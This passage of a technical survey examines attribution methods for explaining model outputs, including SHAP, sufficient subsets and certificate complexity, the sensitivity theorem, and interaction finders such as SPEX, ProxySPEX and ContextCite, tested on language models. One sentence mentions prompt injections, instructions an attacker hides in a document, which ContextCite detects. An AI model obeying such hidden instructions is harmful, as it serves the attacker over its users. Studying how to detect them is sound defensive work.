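where M is the model's greatest curvature, *d* is the number of inputs and L measures how strongly the scores respond to changes in the model. For an exactly linear model M is 0, so the scores and the gradient agree. The second function in the earlier table escapes this limit because it has a sharp corner. Taimeskhanov and Garreau themselves conclude that the usual requirements on attribution scores are too restrictive, but their theorem also supports the reply that simple models are safe. The limit grows with the number of inputs, though, so for a long prompt it guarantees little unless the model is almost linear.

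Practitioners often average the absolute SHAP values of an input over a dataset and discard the input if the average is small. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a function that depends on an input even though the input's SHAP value is zero at every point in the data. This is possible because SHAP also uses the function's outputs on combinations of values that never occur in the data, and those outputs can be chosen to hide the dependence. The paper also proves that an input is safe to discard if its SHAP value is zero for all combinations, including those that never occur together. To include such combinations, an analyst can shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the values.

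Independent masks produce every combination of present and missing parts, so the positive result applies to them. In Létoffé and colleagues' example, the first input has a SHAP value of 0 at (1, 1) and (0, 1), but +1/2 at (1, 0) and −1/2 at (0, 0). Someone who checked all four combinations wouldn't discard the first input. This is consistent with the finding that more explanations don't help in rich classes, because no finite number of explanations covers every point of a continuous space.

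The reply about training is therefore right that misleading scores are much less of a danger in simple models. But the user needs a reason to believe that the model is simple near the input in question, and the scores don't provide one. Günther and colleagues prove their results for tabular data and leave text and language models to future work.

### Rankings that change with retraining

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a different theorem, about retraining the same kind of model. When inputs are strongly correlated, such as an applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio, two training runs can produce equally good models that rank them in opposite orders. No ranking can then agree with every model's scores, stay the same across the models, and order every pair of inputs. A ranking that puts income first contradicts the model that relies more on the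 debt-to-income ratio, and vice versa.

The proof is only a few lines long. The problem seems to be common, since rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets that Caraker and colleagues surveyed. Averaging the scores over many retrained models makes the ranking stable, but the ranking then includes ties. These results don't limit what someone can find out about one fixed model. A developer who wants to know why a deployed language model gave a certain answer has only that model to explain, so there is no other model's ranking to conflict with.

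### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then evaluating the model on changed inputs. Someone who wants to know whether deleting a sentence would change the answer can delete the sentence and run the model, several times if its answers vary. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule out this approach, because it applies only to users who see nothing but the scores.

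Direct evaluation also works for questions about many possible changes. Suppose a developer wants to know whether rewording a sentence can change the output, and can draw rewordings at random. If at least 5% of rewordings change the output, the chance that 59 random ones all leave it unchanged is at most 0.95^59 ≈ 0.048. This calculation doesn't assume that the model is smooth or simple.

Testing takes more runs when the changes that matter are rare. If only one rewording in a thousand alters the output, reaching the same confidence takes about 3,000 runs. It also takes more runs when the developer doesn't know which parts to change together, and a long prompt has too many combinations to try them all. Attribution scores may still help the developer decide which changes to try first, and the developer can then run the model to see whether those changes alter the output. A rejected loan applicant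 who receives only a list of scores can't run the model to check them.

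## Can a few words be enough to fix the output even when influence is spread out?

Instead of scoring every part of a prompt, an explanation can name a set of parts and state that the output stays the same whatever happens to the others. Such a set is a sufficient subset. Let x record which parts of the prompt are present (1) and which are missing (0). A set S is sufficient at x if

f(z) = f(x) for every z that agrees with x on S.

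An exact match is usually too strict for a numerical score, so *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) also gives a version in which the score may change by at most a chosen amount δ.

Theoretical computer scientists call the parts in S, together with their values, a certificate. A function's *certificate complexity* at one input is the size of the smallest certificate for that input. The certificate complexity of the whole function is the largest of these sizes over all inputs. *Optimal Unambiguous DNFs and Alon-Saks-Seymour* (2026) gives these standard definitions.

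We can count the verdict on "Her acting never fails to impress" as positive if the simplified formula gives a score above zero. The words "never", "fails" and "impress" are together sufficient, because the verdict is positive whichever of the other three words are present. No two words are enough. For example, masking every word except "never" and "fails" gives a score of −0.36.

### The size depends on the input

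Suppose a bank approves a loan only if the applicant meets all ten of its requirements, which makes the decision an AND of ten inputs. The bank has to cite all ten requirements to justify an approval, but only one that the applicant failed to justify a rejection.

If each requirement is met with probability one half, only one applicant in 1,024 gets a loan, and the average smallest certificate has 1.01 parts. Yet any nine of the ten requirements together explain only half of the variance. The two results are compatible because the variance criterion uses one set of parts for all applicants, while a certificate can consist of a different requirement for each rejection.

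Other functions have no such easy cases. In a majority vote with an odd number *n* of voters, the smallest certificate always consists of (n + 1)/2 votes for the winner, since a candidate with fewer votes could still lose. For an exclusive-or, the smallest certificate is always the whole input, because changing any one part reverses the output.

A very small certificate can exist even when every part has almost the same tiny influence. The earlier function has 7,100 parts in 710 groups of ten, and its answer is "yes" if at least one group is complete. When fair coins set the parts, switching a given part changes the answer only about 0.1% of the time. Yet whenever the answer is "yes", the ten members of one complete group are enough to fix it. A "no" is much harder to certify, because the certificate must include a missing part from each of the 710 groups.

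Sometimes every input has a small certificate, a few parts that determine the output whatever the rest contains. Suppose a prompt contains a list of 1,024 entries, each "yes" or "no", and ten binary digits that specify which entry the model should report. The ten digits and the chosen entry always determine the answer. But if all the digits and entries are random, the digits alone explain none of the variance in the answer, and the digits plus half of the entries explain only 50%.

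The digits are still influential in this example, since changing one of them changes the answer half of the time. A recent theorem implies that some part must be influential if the output varies and every input has a small certificate. If every input has a certificate of at most *C* parts, you can find the answer by checking at most C² parts, choosing each one based on the earlier results. *Degree vs. Approximate Degree and Quantum Implications of Huang's Sensitivity Theorem* (Aaronson, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) lists the inequalities that imply this. They also imply that no interaction involves more than C² parts, so the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem applies with d = C². *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a function takes values between 0 and 1 and no interaction involves more than *d* parts, some part has an influence of at least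 a fixed power of Var(f)/d, up to a constant factor.

That minimum doesn't depend on how many parts the prompt has. So if every input has a small certificate and the output varies a reasonable amount, influence can't be spread thinly over all the parts. Influence can be spread thinly in the function with 710 groups only because its "no" answers need large certificates.

Mathematicians already knew this for yes/no outputs. The new theorem extends it to scores such as the probability of an answer. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he and Andris Ambainis posed the conjecture in 2009 because of what it implies about quantum computers. Blanc and colleagues credit the proof to David Turturean, who used a research system built by the company Physical Superintelligence and an unreleased Anthropic model.

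### What single changes reveal about certificates

The sensitivity of a yes/no function at an input is the number of parts that would each change the answer if switched alone. Every sufficient subset must contain all of these parts, so the smallest certificate is at least as large as the sensitivity.

Low sensitivity at a particular input doesn't guarantee a small certificate there. If 101 people vote by majority and all vote "yes", changing any single vote leaves the result the same, so the sensitivity is zero. But the smallest certificate has 51 votes, because fewer wouldn't guarantee a majority. The same function is very sensitive when the vote is 51 to 50, since changing any one of the 51 winning votes changes the result.

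The sensitivity conjecture, which was open for nearly 30 years, says in effect that this always happens. Let *s* be the highest sensitivity at any input. Ambainis, Prūsis and Vihrovs (2015), in *Sensitivity versus Certificate Complexity of Boolean Functions*, point out that the conjecture is equivalent to a claim about certificates, namely that the largest certificate size *C* is at most some fixed power of *s*. The best limit they could prove grew exponentially with *s*. Huang (2019) proved the conjecture in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, with an argument of less than two pages. Combined with earlier results, it gives

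s ≤ C ≤ s⁵.

The 2ⁿ masked versions of a prompt are the corners of an *n*-dimensional cube, and an edge joins any two versions that differ in one part. Huang's main step is to show that if someone selects more than half of the corners, at least one selected corner has √n or more selected neighbors.

Suppose the function f has an interaction among all *n* parts. Then f can't agree with the exclusive-or of those parts on exactly half of the corners, so either the corners where they agree or those where they disagree make up more than half of the cube. Let G be the larger group. Moving along an edge always changes the exclusive-or, so moving along an edge between two corners in G also changes f. By Huang's result, some corner in G has at least √n neighbors in G, so the sensitivity there is at least √n. If the largest interaction has only *d* parts, the same argument with the other parts held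 fixed shows that the sensitivity s is at least √d. No interaction can therefore involve more than s² parts.

A group of parts is pivotal if switching all of them together changes the answer. Huang's theorem implies that an input has at most s⁴ pivotal groups that don't overlap. We can choose such groups one at a time, each with no smaller pivotal group inside it, until no more are available. The parts in these groups form a sufficient subset, or certificate, because if changing other parts could change the answer, those parts would contain another group to choose. Each group has at most *s* members, because once the whole group is switched, switching any one member back restores the original answer, so every member counts toward the sensitivity at that point. The certificate therefore has at most s⁴ × s = s⁵ parts.

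The theorem limits how fast certificates grow with *s*, but it guarantees very little for a prompt of ordinary length. When *s* is 10, it allows a certificate of up to 100,000 parts. The older exponential limit from Ambainis and colleagues is about 4,900 parts for the same *s*, and the new limit is lower only when *s* is at least 18. To use the theorem, an investigator would also need to know the highest sensitivity over all masked versions of the prompt. Deleting single parts from the original prompt may show no sensitivity at all, as in the unanimous vote.

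### When several parts would each be enough

If ten documents in a prompt all state the same fact, the model's answer is like an OR with every input equal to 1. Any one document is a sufficient subset, so an explanation that lists only one is correct but leaves out the other nine. A developer who finds that the fact is outdated and deletes only the listed document will get the same wrong answer.

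With on/off masks, leave-one-out finds exactly the parts that belong to every sufficient subset. If deleting a part changes the output, every sufficient subset must include it. Otherwise, the remaining parts form a sufficient subset on their own. For the ten documents, no part belongs to every sufficient subset, so all the leave-one-out scores are zero.

Listing all the smallest sufficient subsets would reveal the redundancy, but there can be too many. When 11 voters agree unanimously, 462 different groups of six votes are each enough to decide the result. A shorter option is to report the smallest sufficient subset and the smallest set of parts whose removal changes the output. Refaeli and colleagues call a set that can change the prediction contrastive, and note that a set is contrastive exactly when the remaining parts are not sufficient.

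Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to give each part a score in such cases. Their degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing this part alone would alter the output. A part that already makes a difference on its own has a responsibility of 1. For 11 parts that are all present, the measures are:

| Function | Smallest sufficient subset | Smallest set whose removal changes the output | Shapley value of each part | Responsibility of each part |
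|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 11 | 1 | 1/11 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 11 | 1/11 | 1/11 |
| Majority | 6 | 6 | 1/11 | 1/6 |
| Exclusive-or | 11 | 1 | 1/11 | 1 |

The Shapley values are the same in every row because they split a total of 1 equally. Responsibility shows how close each part is to making a difference, which is more useful to someone planning an edit. But responsibilities don't add up to the output, so they can't be used to divide a payment. They also describe only one way of changing the output, and they give AND and exclusive-or the same scores even though removing two parts changes the output of AND but not of exclusive-or.

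Repeating a document can also shift credit to other parts of the prompt. Suppose the model needs the question and at least one of *m* copies of a document. When the parts return in random order, a copy raises the score only if the question is already there and no other copy is. The question must therefore come before all the copies, which has probability 1/(m + 1). The copies' total Shapley value is thus 1/2 for one copy, 1/3 for two and 1/6 for five, and the question gets the rest. The question's responsibility is 1 for any number of copies, while each copy's is 1/m.

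### A test with repeated and overlapping context

In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) study redundancy in prompts. They describe someone who asks three people, A, B and C, for directions to a café. A says to walk two blocks and turn left, B repeats this, and C says to take the second right. The person turns left. They argue that an explanation should credit mainly A, because B adds nothing new and C contradicts what the person did.

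They propose a score called RISE, which measures how much information a part of the prompt gives about the output beyond what the rest of the prompt already gives. In symbols, the score before rescaling is

I(Y; c_i | C₋ᵢ) = E[ log ( p(Y | c_i, C₋ᵢ) / p(Y | C₋ᵢ) ) ],

where Y is the output, c_i is the part and C₋ᵢ is the rest of the prompt. RISE then divides each part's score by the total, so that the scores add up to 1.

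The formula doesn't support the verdict in the café example. Sengupta and colleagues prove that RISE gives two exact duplicates a score of zero each, since each adds nothing once the other is known, so A gets no credit if B repeats it exactly. Leave-one-out has the same problem with redundant documents, and RISE shares it because the expression inside its average is a log-probability with the part minus a log-probability without it.

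For the experiments, the team divided prompts into units such as instructions, retrieved passages and the question. They then duplicated, paraphrased, reordered or overlapped some of the units, and compared explanations only when the model's output stayed the same. They compared RISE with attention weights and with a method that removes units one at a time. The main tests used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and questions from SQuAD, a public dataset:

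| Measure | Attention | Removing units | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the ranking (higher is better) | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Overlap between top-five lists (higher is better) | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Splitting of credit between duplicates (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Extra effect of removing top-ranked rather than bottom-ranked units (higher is better) | −3.15 | 3.79 | 3.79 |
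| Splitting of credit between overlapping passages (lower is better) | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows come from a separate test with 30 examples, in which RISE and leave-one-out score identically. That test is good evidence against attention weights but gives no reason to prefer RISE to leave-one-out. In the other test, attention split credit between duplicates less than RISE did. When Sengupta and colleagues separate the results by type of change, they report splitting scores of only 0.06 to 0.10 for RISE, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.50 in the main results.

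In one of Sengupta and colleagues' examples, removing units one at a time assigned 92% of the credit to the question, while a lighter version of RISE assigned it almost none and divided the credit among the instructions and passages. They consider the 92% an error because the model needs a question whatever the passages contain. But if removing the question changes the answer, every sufficient subset must include it. Someone who wants to know which passage supplied the answer should hold the question fixed and score only the passages, instead of using a score that makes the question look irrelevant.

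### How hard is it to find the smallest subset?

A simple way to find a sufficient subset is to start with the complete prompt and go through its parts in some order, dropping each one if the remaining parts are still sufficient. The result is subset-minimal, meaning that no part of it can be dropped, but it may still be much larger than the smallest sufficient subset. Suppose the output is "yes" if part A is present or if B, C and D are all present. If A is dropped first, the search ends with B, C and D, although A alone is enough.

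Each step also requires checking that no replacement of the dropped parts changes the output. An investigator who can only run the model must try every combination to be certain. If a prompt has 20 parts and the candidate subset has three, this takes 2¹⁷, or 131,072, runs.

Even with access to a model's weights, it can be hard to tell whether a few inputs are enough to fix its output. Refaeli and colleagues study networks that add up separate terms. They prove that deciding whether such a network has a sufficient subset of at most a given size is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even if each term depends on at most a constant number of inputs. Σ₂ᵖ is the class of yes/no problems that ask whether some choice passes an easy check against every possible response. Here the choice is a subset, and the responses are all the ways to replace the other inputs. Under standard assumptions, solving such a problem can require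 exponentially many calls to a program that checks one subset at a time, and each check is NP-hard.

The search is much simpler when the inputs don't interact. Suppose an applicant's score is 5, a positive score means approval, and replacing each of the five inputs can lower the score by at most 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, respectively. These losses add up, so the best strategy is to free the inputs with the smallest losses first. Freeing the first two leaves a score of at least 2, so the applicant is still approved. Freeing the third as well could lower the score by 6 in total and reverse the decision. The smallest sufficient subset therefore has three inputs.

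When inputs interact, the worst replacement for one term may not be the worst for another. In an example from Refaeli and colleagues, the score is the sum of two terms that share an input. When the shared input is 0, the terms are −2 and 3, and when it is 1, they are 3 and −2. The total is always 1, so the decision is safe, but adding up each term's worst case gives −4. An algorithm that adds up separate worst cases never accepts an unsafe subset as sufficient, but it may keep more inputs than necessary.

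The search becomes easier again if the interactions are sparse. Refaeli and colleagues group all inputs that interact directly or through a chain of other inputs. If every group is small, the losses from different groups add up, and the number of solver calls grows only linearly with the size of the model. Each call is still NP-hard in the worst case, though it involves only one small group. A group can be large even when each interaction involves only two inputs. If input 1 interacts with input 2, input 2 with input 3 and so on, all the inputs belong to one group.

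The team tested this on nine tabular datasets, using models they had built to have sparse interactions. On all nine, their method found smaller subsets on average than two versions of the one-at-a-time search. Its subsets contained 19.5% of the inputs on an income dataset, compared with 25.7% and 23.7% for the two searches, and 21.1% on a credit dataset, compared with 55.2% and 62.3%. These subsets are guaranteed to fix the output only for small changes to the other inputs, and Refaeli and colleagues say that current verification programs can't handle state-of-the-art networks. For a language model, an exact search is realistic only when the prompt has few parts and each is either kept or masked.

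### Subsets that are usually enough

A less demanding explanation allows some exceptions. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) define the relevance error of a subset S as

P[ f(z) ≠ f(x) | z agrees with x on S ],

the probability that the output changes when random values replace everything outside S. In their example, a bank approves an applicant, and a subset that guarantees the approval might need six conditions, including income, debt, citizenship and time in employment. If the explanation names only an income of at least $65,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of at most 30%, the relevance error might be 2%. Of the applicants who match on those two conditions, 98% would get the same decision.

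This relaxation can make an explanation much shorter. In the unanimous vote of 101 people, a certificate needs 51 votes. If fair coins decide the other votes, fixing 16 "yes" votes gives a 96% chance that "yes" wins. The relaxation doesn't help with an exclusive-or, because the output is 50–50 whenever a fair coin decides even one part.

The 96% figure depends on using coin flips for the other 85 votes. If the investigator deletes those votes instead and keeps only the 16, the result is "no". As with shares of variance, a claim that a subset is "98% sufficient" has no definite meaning until the investigator has chosen the reference distribution.

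If we use the same set of parts for every input of a yes/no function, the set's average relevance error is proportional to the share of variance it leaves unexplained. The error at one input can be much lower than this average, so a short explanation may work for one prompt even when no fixed set of parts works for most prompts.

Allowing exceptions makes it easier to check a subset but not to find the best one. An investigator can check a subset by trying random replacements, as with the rewordings of a sentence. But Koriche and colleagues report that, for neural networks, deciding whether a good enough subset of a given size exists is NPᴾᴾ-hard. Problems in that class combine a search over many candidates with a count of how many cases each one gets right. Even approximating the smallest subset is hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a subset within a factor of d^0.99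 of the smallest for inputs with *d* features, which is hardly better than the factor of *d* guaranteed by naming all the features.

Practical methods therefore give up some guarantee. Anchors, a method from 2018, adds conditions until sampling suggests that the prediction holds often enough, but it can't guarantee that the list of conditions is short. Koriche and colleagues also describe an approach by Blanc, Lange and Tan, who fit a decision tree that agrees with the model on most inputs. The tests along an input's path through the tree serve as the explanation for that input. If typical inputs have small certificates, the tree can be small enough to learn efficiently. The guarantee covers most random inputs, but the input a user asks about may be an exception.

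### Fragments that are enough for the model

A quick test of whether a few words are sufficient is to keep them and delete everything else. In the film review, "impress" passes this test, since it scores +0.37 on its own. But it isn't a sufficient subset, because adding "never" back lowers the score to −0.61 and makes the verdict negative. Deleting the other words is only one of the many ways to replace them, so passing this test doesn't establish sufficiency.

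A model may also have a default answer. If it labels a blank prompt as positive, then no words from a review are needed to reproduce a positive label. An investigator should therefore run the model on an empty prompt before attributing the output to a fragment.

In 2018, Shi Feng and colleagues used this kind of test to show how little input a model may need. They repeatedly removed the word that seemed least important, as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. One model read a passage about Nikola Tesla and answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The team reduced the question to the single word "did" without changing the answer, and the model's confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People who saw shortened questions like this could rarely make sense of them.

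Brandon Carter and colleagues later found that image classifiers behave similarly, making confident predictions even with 95% of an image masked. The remaining pixels made no sense to people, but they contained statistical patterns that also held in the test images. A fragment that makes no sense to people can therefore correctly explain a model's behavior. Readers would be wrong to assume, though, that the model uses the fragment as a person would, or that the rest of the input had no effect when the model was given all of it.

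The models in these studies are much older than current ones. A more recent study asks whether models themselves know when part of an input is enough. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested ten models that process both text and images, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model received only half of its input, such as a film's plot summary without the poster. It gave an answer, predicted what it would answer with the missing half and stated whether the available half was sufficient. The team then supplied the missing half and compared the answers:

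| Task | Answers that changed (median) |
|---|---|
| Film genres from a plot summary and a poster | 70.1% |
| Maximum flow through a network, shown as text and as an image | 34.4% |
| Driving questions with two sets of camera views | 28.7% |
| Whether a function is even, odd or neither, shown as text and as an image | 7.4% |

The models predicted far fewer changes, with a median of at most 9.6% on any task. The figure for film genres is high partly because the test counted an answer as changed if even one genre was different. The prompt also included a remark that repeating the answer was normal if the missing half would add nothing. When the team removed this remark for two models, the median predicted change on film genres rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, but the models still underestimated the changes in most of the reworded tests.

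The network-flow task tests redundancy directly, because its text and image contain the same information. When given both, the models claimed in 88.3% of cases that either one alone would have led to the same answer, but this was true in only 54.6%. Parts of a prompt that are redundant for a person or a perfect reasoner may therefore not be redundant for the model.

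## How much do parts of a prompt interact in language models?

If each part of a prompt is independently kept or removed with equal probability, the best additive surrogate, which has one weight per part, captures all the main effects and none of the interactions. Its faithfulness (R²) therefore equals the sum of the first-order indices. The remaining variance is due to interactions if the same masked prompt always gets the same score, as it does when the score is the log-probability of a fixed answer.

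Kang and colleagues fitted such surrogates for three tasks while testing SPEX (Spectral Explainer), their method for finding interactions. In the first, DistilBERT judged whether each of 160 film reviews was positive, and each word counted as a part. In the other two, Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, answered 100 questions from each of the public datasets HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and each sentence counted as a part. DROP questions require steps such as counting or sorting the facts in a paragraph, and each word counted as a part. The team replaced masked parts with a token for an unknown word. The output score was the model's raw score for "positive" in the first task, and was based on the log-probability of the original answer in the other two.

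For short inputs, they could also fit surrogates with a term for every pair, every triple and sometimes every set of four. The average R² on random test masks was:

| Input | Single parts only | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Up to sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Reviews of 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | – |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
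| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | – |

The increase from one column to the next is the share of the variance due to interactions of that size. In the shortest reviews, main effects account for 84%, pairs for 12% and larger sets for the rest, so the mean dimension is about 1.2. In the shortest HotpotQA prompts, main effects account for only 38%. Sets of five or more sentences account for up to 16%, and if they account for the full 16%, the mean dimension is at least 2.4.

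Much of the interaction measured on HotpotQA may come from using masks that remove half of the text on questions that need several facts. If an answer simply requires two sentences, main effects account for 67% of the variance when each sentence is kept with probability 0.5, and 95% when it is kept with probability 0.9. If the answer requires three sentences, the figures are 43% and 90%.

### How SPEX finds a few large interactions

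A long prompt has too many pairs and triples of parts to fit a term for each, so SPEX assumes that only a few of the Fourier coefficients are large and searches for those.

It starts with every part masked and picks eight random groups of parts. Each group has a switch that toggles all its members between masked and present. The 256 settings of the eight switches produce 256 masked prompts. Flipping a switch changes the sign of a Fourier term if the term's set contains an odd number of that group's members. If two terms change sign with exactly the same switches, their coefficients can't be separated using these prompts and get added together. The function's coefficients thus fall into 256 bins. If few coefficients are large, most bins contain at most one large one.

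The next step identifies the set of parts behind a bin's large term. When the investigator repeats all 256 runs with the same extra part reversed in each, the bin's value changes sign only if the set includes that part. Testing parts one by one would take 1,000 repetitions for 1,000 parts. SPEX instead reverses combinations of parts, chosen using an error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communications. The small coefficients in the bin can make some of the signs wrong, but a decoder can still recover the set if its size plus the number of wrong signs is at most five.

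When SPEX finds a coefficient, it subtracts it from the bins and tries to decode them again. It does this with three independent choices of groups, because two large terms that share a bin in one choice will usually be in different bins in another. A prompt with 974 to 1,992 parts needs 55 repetitions in addition to the original runs, so the total is 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 model runs.

For longer inputs, SPEX compares with the additive surrogate as follows:

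| Input | Additive R² | SPEX R² | Terms SPEX used (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of 64–127 words | 0.66 | 0.87 | 118 |
| Reviews of 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 | 82 |
| DROP, 128–255 words | 0.43 | 0.67 | 59 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | 0.55 | 36 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 | 73 |

Kang and colleagues summarize the improvement on long inputs as up to 20%. For inputs of at least 64 parts, the gains in R² range from 0.04 to 0.24. For the longest reviews, SPEX with 82 terms predicts the score better than the additive surrogate, which has a separate weight for each of more than 1,000 words.

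However, SPEX finds only some of the interactions. In those long reviews, the additive surrogate leaves 41% of the variance unexplained. DistilBERT always gives the same masked review the same score, so apart from small estimation errors, all of this comes from interactions. The few that SPEX finds account for about 12 points, which is a useful amount. The other 29 must come from interactions that are too small, too numerous or too large for SPEX to decode.

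Some of the interactions match what people would expect. In HotpotQA, people have labeled the sentences needed to answer each question, and there are never more than three. In one prompt of 128 sentences, the largest three-way interaction that SPEX found was between the three labeled sentences. Across the dataset, SPEX's ten most important interactions contained a larger proportion of labeled sentences than those of two other interaction methods.

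### The trolley that was heading away

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a reasoning error in a modified trolley problem. In their version, the runaway trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, and pulling the lever might cause physical strain because "you haven't yet stretched". The model must judge whether the statement that you should not pull the lever is true or false. The right answer is "true", but GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

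SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". These words also appear in the usual version of the trolley problem, which suggests that the model was answering that version instead of the one in the prompt.

Butler and colleagues nearly eliminated this reasoning error by replacing four words with synonyms, but replacing only "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. This is good evidence that the wording caused the error and that "trolley" alone didn't. It is weaker evidence for a four-way interaction, because "pulling" and "lever" might have been enough to cause the error without the other two words. Separating a four-way interaction from smaller ones requires testing all 16 combinations of original words and synonyms.

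Llama-3.2-3B did almost as badly on this prompt, with 11.8% correct answers, but for different reasons. SPEX detected a large interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet", and negative main effects for many words in the last sentence. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though its remark about stretching is another reason not to pull the lever. Two models can therefore make the same mistake on the same prompt because of different interactions.

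### Large interactions usually contain smaller ones

SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for a prompt of 100 parts, which is too many for a large model. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many. It relies on what Butler and colleagues call hierarchy, meaning that if a set of parts has a large Fourier coefficient, the sets made by dropping one part usually have large coefficients too.

To measure this, they took the *k* largest coefficients for an input, dropped one member at a time from each coefficient's set, and counted how often the smaller set's coefficient was also among the *k* largest. The rate was above 80% for every *k* they tried, both on 20 film reviews and on 20 examples from a task that matches images with captions.

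This figure partly reflects how Butler and colleagues define the rate. Dropping the only member of a single-part set leaves the empty set, whose coefficient is the mean score. The mean is usually among the largest coefficients, so single parts nearly always count as successes. If half of the top terms are single parts, an overall rate of 80% means that only about 60% of the actual interactions succeed. They also used a stricter measure that requires every subset of a set to be large. This measure fell as they included more terms, but they conclude that it still supports hierarchy.

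"Her acting never fails to impress" is a partial exception. In the simplified formula, the largest coefficient belongs to the pair "never" and "fails", although neither word has a large coefficient of its own. The next four belong to the empty set, "impress", "fails" with "impress", and all three words together. The overall rate for these five is 63%. Negation may often produce this pattern because it reverses the effect of another word instead of adding to it.

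ProxySPEX uses hierarchy by imitating the language model with gradient-boosted trees, which take less compute to run. It runs the language model on random masks and fits the trees to the results. Each tree predicts the score by checking whether particular parts are present, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Training picks these checks greedily, so it easily finds an interaction if one of its members already has an effect alone.

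The Fourier coefficients of a tree can then be calculated exactly, without running the language model again. If a tree first asks about part A, let L be the formula for the branch where A is present and M the formula for the branch where it is missing. The whole tree equals

(L + M)/2 + s_A × (L − M)/2,

where s_A is +1 if A is present and −1 if it is masked. For the AND function, L is 1/2 + s_B/2 and M is 0, so the result is 1/4 + s_B/4 + s_A/4 + s_A s_B/4, the same as before. Applying this rule at every question and adding up the trees gives all the coefficients.

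For both film reviews and captions, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set of trees. Butler and colleagues also tested ProxySPEX on HotpotQA and DROP. The main text lists two Llama models with 8 billion parameters for these tests, while the appendix lists the 3-billion-parameter model from the SPEX experiments. Across the four tasks, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than the LASSO, the additive baseline. As the number of masks increased, the LASSO stopped improving while ProxySPEX kept improving. More runs wouldn't have helped the LASSO, because an additive formula can capture only main effects, however much data it is fitted to.

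ProxySPEX is weakest when interactions have no hierarchy. Its trees performed poorly on an artificial function made of ten random five-way interactions with no smaller terms. ProxySPEX could therefore make a prompt look more additive than it is if the prompt's important interactions resemble an exclusive-or.

### When adding up single sentences works well

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) reached a more favorable conclusion about additive surrogates. Their method treats each sentence as a part, randomly deletes half of them on average, and fits a LASSO to the results. They tested it on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: two for question answering, including HotpotQA, and one of news articles to summarize. They explained each sentence of the model's answer separately.

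In one example, Llama-3-8B used a 98-sentence text to answer a question about the weather in Antarctica. Two sentences accounted for most of the response. The effect of removing both was nearly the sum of the effects of removing each one, so the plotted results formed four clusters, one for each combination of keeping or removing the two sentences. ContextCite needed only 32 runs to find this, while leave-one-out would need 98 in addition to the original run.

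Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that such cases are common. They counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of the statement by at least a factor of two, and usually only a few sentences met this threshold, even in long texts. The method also ranked prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document, first in more than 95% of cases. A successful injection is close to the ideal case for attribution because the answer depends mostly on one passage that is unrelated to the rest.

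Their results seem to conflict with those of Kang and colleagues, who found that additive surrogates explained only about half of the variance on HotpotQA, partly because the two studies used different measures. ContextCite's main test for random masks is a rank correlation, which measures how well the surrogate orders the masked prompts. An additive surrogate with an R² of 0.53, the figure for long HotpotQA prompts, has an ordinary correlation of about 0.73 with the true score, so it can order many prompts correctly and still miss nearly half of the variance. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also compared ContextCite only with methods that score single sentences, such as attention weights and gradients, so the comparison couldn't show what modeling interactions would add.

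How much parts interact also depends on the output score. ContextCite predicts the logit of the statement's probability p, log(p/(1 − p)), and parts that don't interact on this scale can still interact on the probability scale. For example, if two sentences each add 4 to a logit of −2, either one alone raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.88, but both together raise it only to 0.998, so they are largely redundant in terms of probability.

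A short list of sentences is often a good guide to what produced a model's statement, especially when the statement repeats a fact from the text. It is less reliable for predicting the effect of deleting several of those sentences at once.

### Testing every combination

When a prompt has only a few parts, an investigator can test every combination instead of a sample. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, did this for the question "3+2=". Before the question, they placed any subset of ten solved examples, five correct and five wrong, along with one of seven instructions or none, which gave 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts. They scored each prompt by the probability that the next token was "5", divided by that probability when the prompt contained only the question.

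An additive regression explained 72% of the variation in Mistral-7B and 76% (77% in the abstract) in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Because the experiment includes each combination exactly once, the main effects together account for these same shares, and interactions account for the remaining 28% and 24%.

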